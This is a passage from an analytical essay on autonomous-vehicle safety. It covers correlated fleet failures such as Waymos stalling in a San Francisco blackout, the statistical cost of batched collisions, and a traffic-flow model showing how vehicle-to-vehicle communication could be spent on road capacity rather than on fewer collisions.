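Self-driving cars can also fail together without an attacker. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many Waymos stopped at junctions, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that a surge of requests had caused delays. Human drivers also struggle with dead traffic lights, but they don't depend on shared remote staff.

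The main harm in that case was congestion. A controlled stop is often the safest response for one car that cannot determine how to proceed, but the case shows why it can be a bad policy for hundreds at once. If a radio failure made every connected car in a district stop, they could block ambulances and fire engines. Cars that can continue safely on their own sensors avoid this problem.

Shared faults can also cause collisions. The flooded-road fault that led to Waymo's 2026 recall was in the software, so it could affect many cars in the same storm. V2V makes cars share more, including the radio channel and the system that issues certificates.

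Such faults count towards the average value of a. If a bad update made two self-driving cars 100 times as likely to collide for one day a year, the yearly average of a would rise by 27%. A company can limit this by trying new software on a few cars first. If 1% of self-driving cars had the update, only about 2% of encounters between self-driving cars would involve an updated car.

Shared faults also make a good safety record less informative. A fleet could have a spotless record because the rare event that confuses all its cars hasn't happened yet. The earlier calculation, in which Waymos might need a billion miles without a serious collision between two of them to show that a is below h, assumed independent collisions. If collisions came in batches of ten, with one fault causing each batch, the batches would be a tenth as frequent for the same collision rate, and the same proof would take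 about ten billion miles.

### Spending the safety on capacity

Even if V2V works as intended, it might not make cars much safer. When better information lowers the risk of following at a given distance, cars can keep that distance and collide less, or they can follow more closely and fit more traffic on the road.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the robotic uncertainty of fully autonomous traffic*, modelled this choice for a lane with identical self-driving cars and no V2V. Each car aims for a set time gap, but errors in its sensors and controls make the real distance vary around the target. If the distance shrinks to nothing, the cars collide and block the lane for 30 to 60 minutes. The average flow is then

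(3,600 ÷ gap in seconds) ÷ (1 + collisions per hour × hours to clear one)

A shorter gap, measured from the front of one car to the front of the next, raises the first part but also causes more collisions. The table applies the model to 5 kilometres of road at 90 km/h. The calculation treats the published error size of 0.05 as a variance, the only interpretation that fits the published results.

| Time gap | Cars per hour without collisions | Cars per hour with collisions | Time between collisions in flowing traffic |
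|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 1,440 | 1,440 | About a year |
| 2.0 s | 1,800 | 1,765 | 44 hours |
| 1.9 s | 1,895 | 1,791 | 15 hours |
| 1.5 s | 2,400 | 449 | 12 minutes |

Traffic flow is highest at a gap of about 1.9 seconds. At that gap, the lane carries 24% more cars than at 2.5 seconds but has nearly 600 times as many collisions. A road manager who considered only flow would choose a gap that almost nobody would accept as safe.

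The collision rates are far too high to be realistic. At a gap of 2 seconds, these cars would run into each other about four times per million miles, roughly 100 times as often as Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead in the IIHS data. One reason is that the typical error in the model is nearly 8 metres. The model also treats every tenth of a second as a new chance to collide and assumes that collisions are independent. On real roads, too, a little extra capacity close to the maximum flow would probably lead to a great many more collisions.

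V2V could ease the trade-off by making the distance between cars less variable. Suppose the authorities allow each pair of cars a collision probability of one in 10 billion per tenth of a second. In the model, the gap must then be 2.4 seconds, and the lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour. If V2V halved the variance and the gap stayed the same, collisions would practically disappear. But cars could instead shorten the gap to 1.4 seconds and stay within the limit. The lane would then carry about 2,600 cars an hour, and each car would be no safer than before.

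Li and colleagues assume that society and government set the acceptable risk and the amount of traffic the road must carry, while manufacturers control speed and gap. Manufacturers may have little reason to choose very short gaps on their own. A car that follows one second closer arrives only one second earlier, and its maker may have to pay for any collision. A road authority that wants to avoid building another lane, or a fleet whose cars often queue behind each other, is more likely to push for shorter gaps.

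The gap doesn't have to be the same all day. In the model, the best gap for light traffic is the longest one that still lets every car through, which would be 3 seconds for 1,200 cars an hour. High speeds also do better in the model, because a fixed time gap then leaves more metres between cars. This result is a weak argument for raising speed limits, since the model includes collisions and the time to clear them but not injuries.

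Regulators could prevent cars from trading all the safety benefit for road capacity by requiring a gap that would be safe with on-board sensors alone. At 108 km/h, that gap is 28 metres instead of 22, based on the earlier braking calculation with its allowance for unequal brakes. With cars 5 metres long, the rule would reduce a lane's theoretical capacity by about 18%, from 4,000 cars an hour to 3,270, but a car that stopped receiving messages would still have room to brake.
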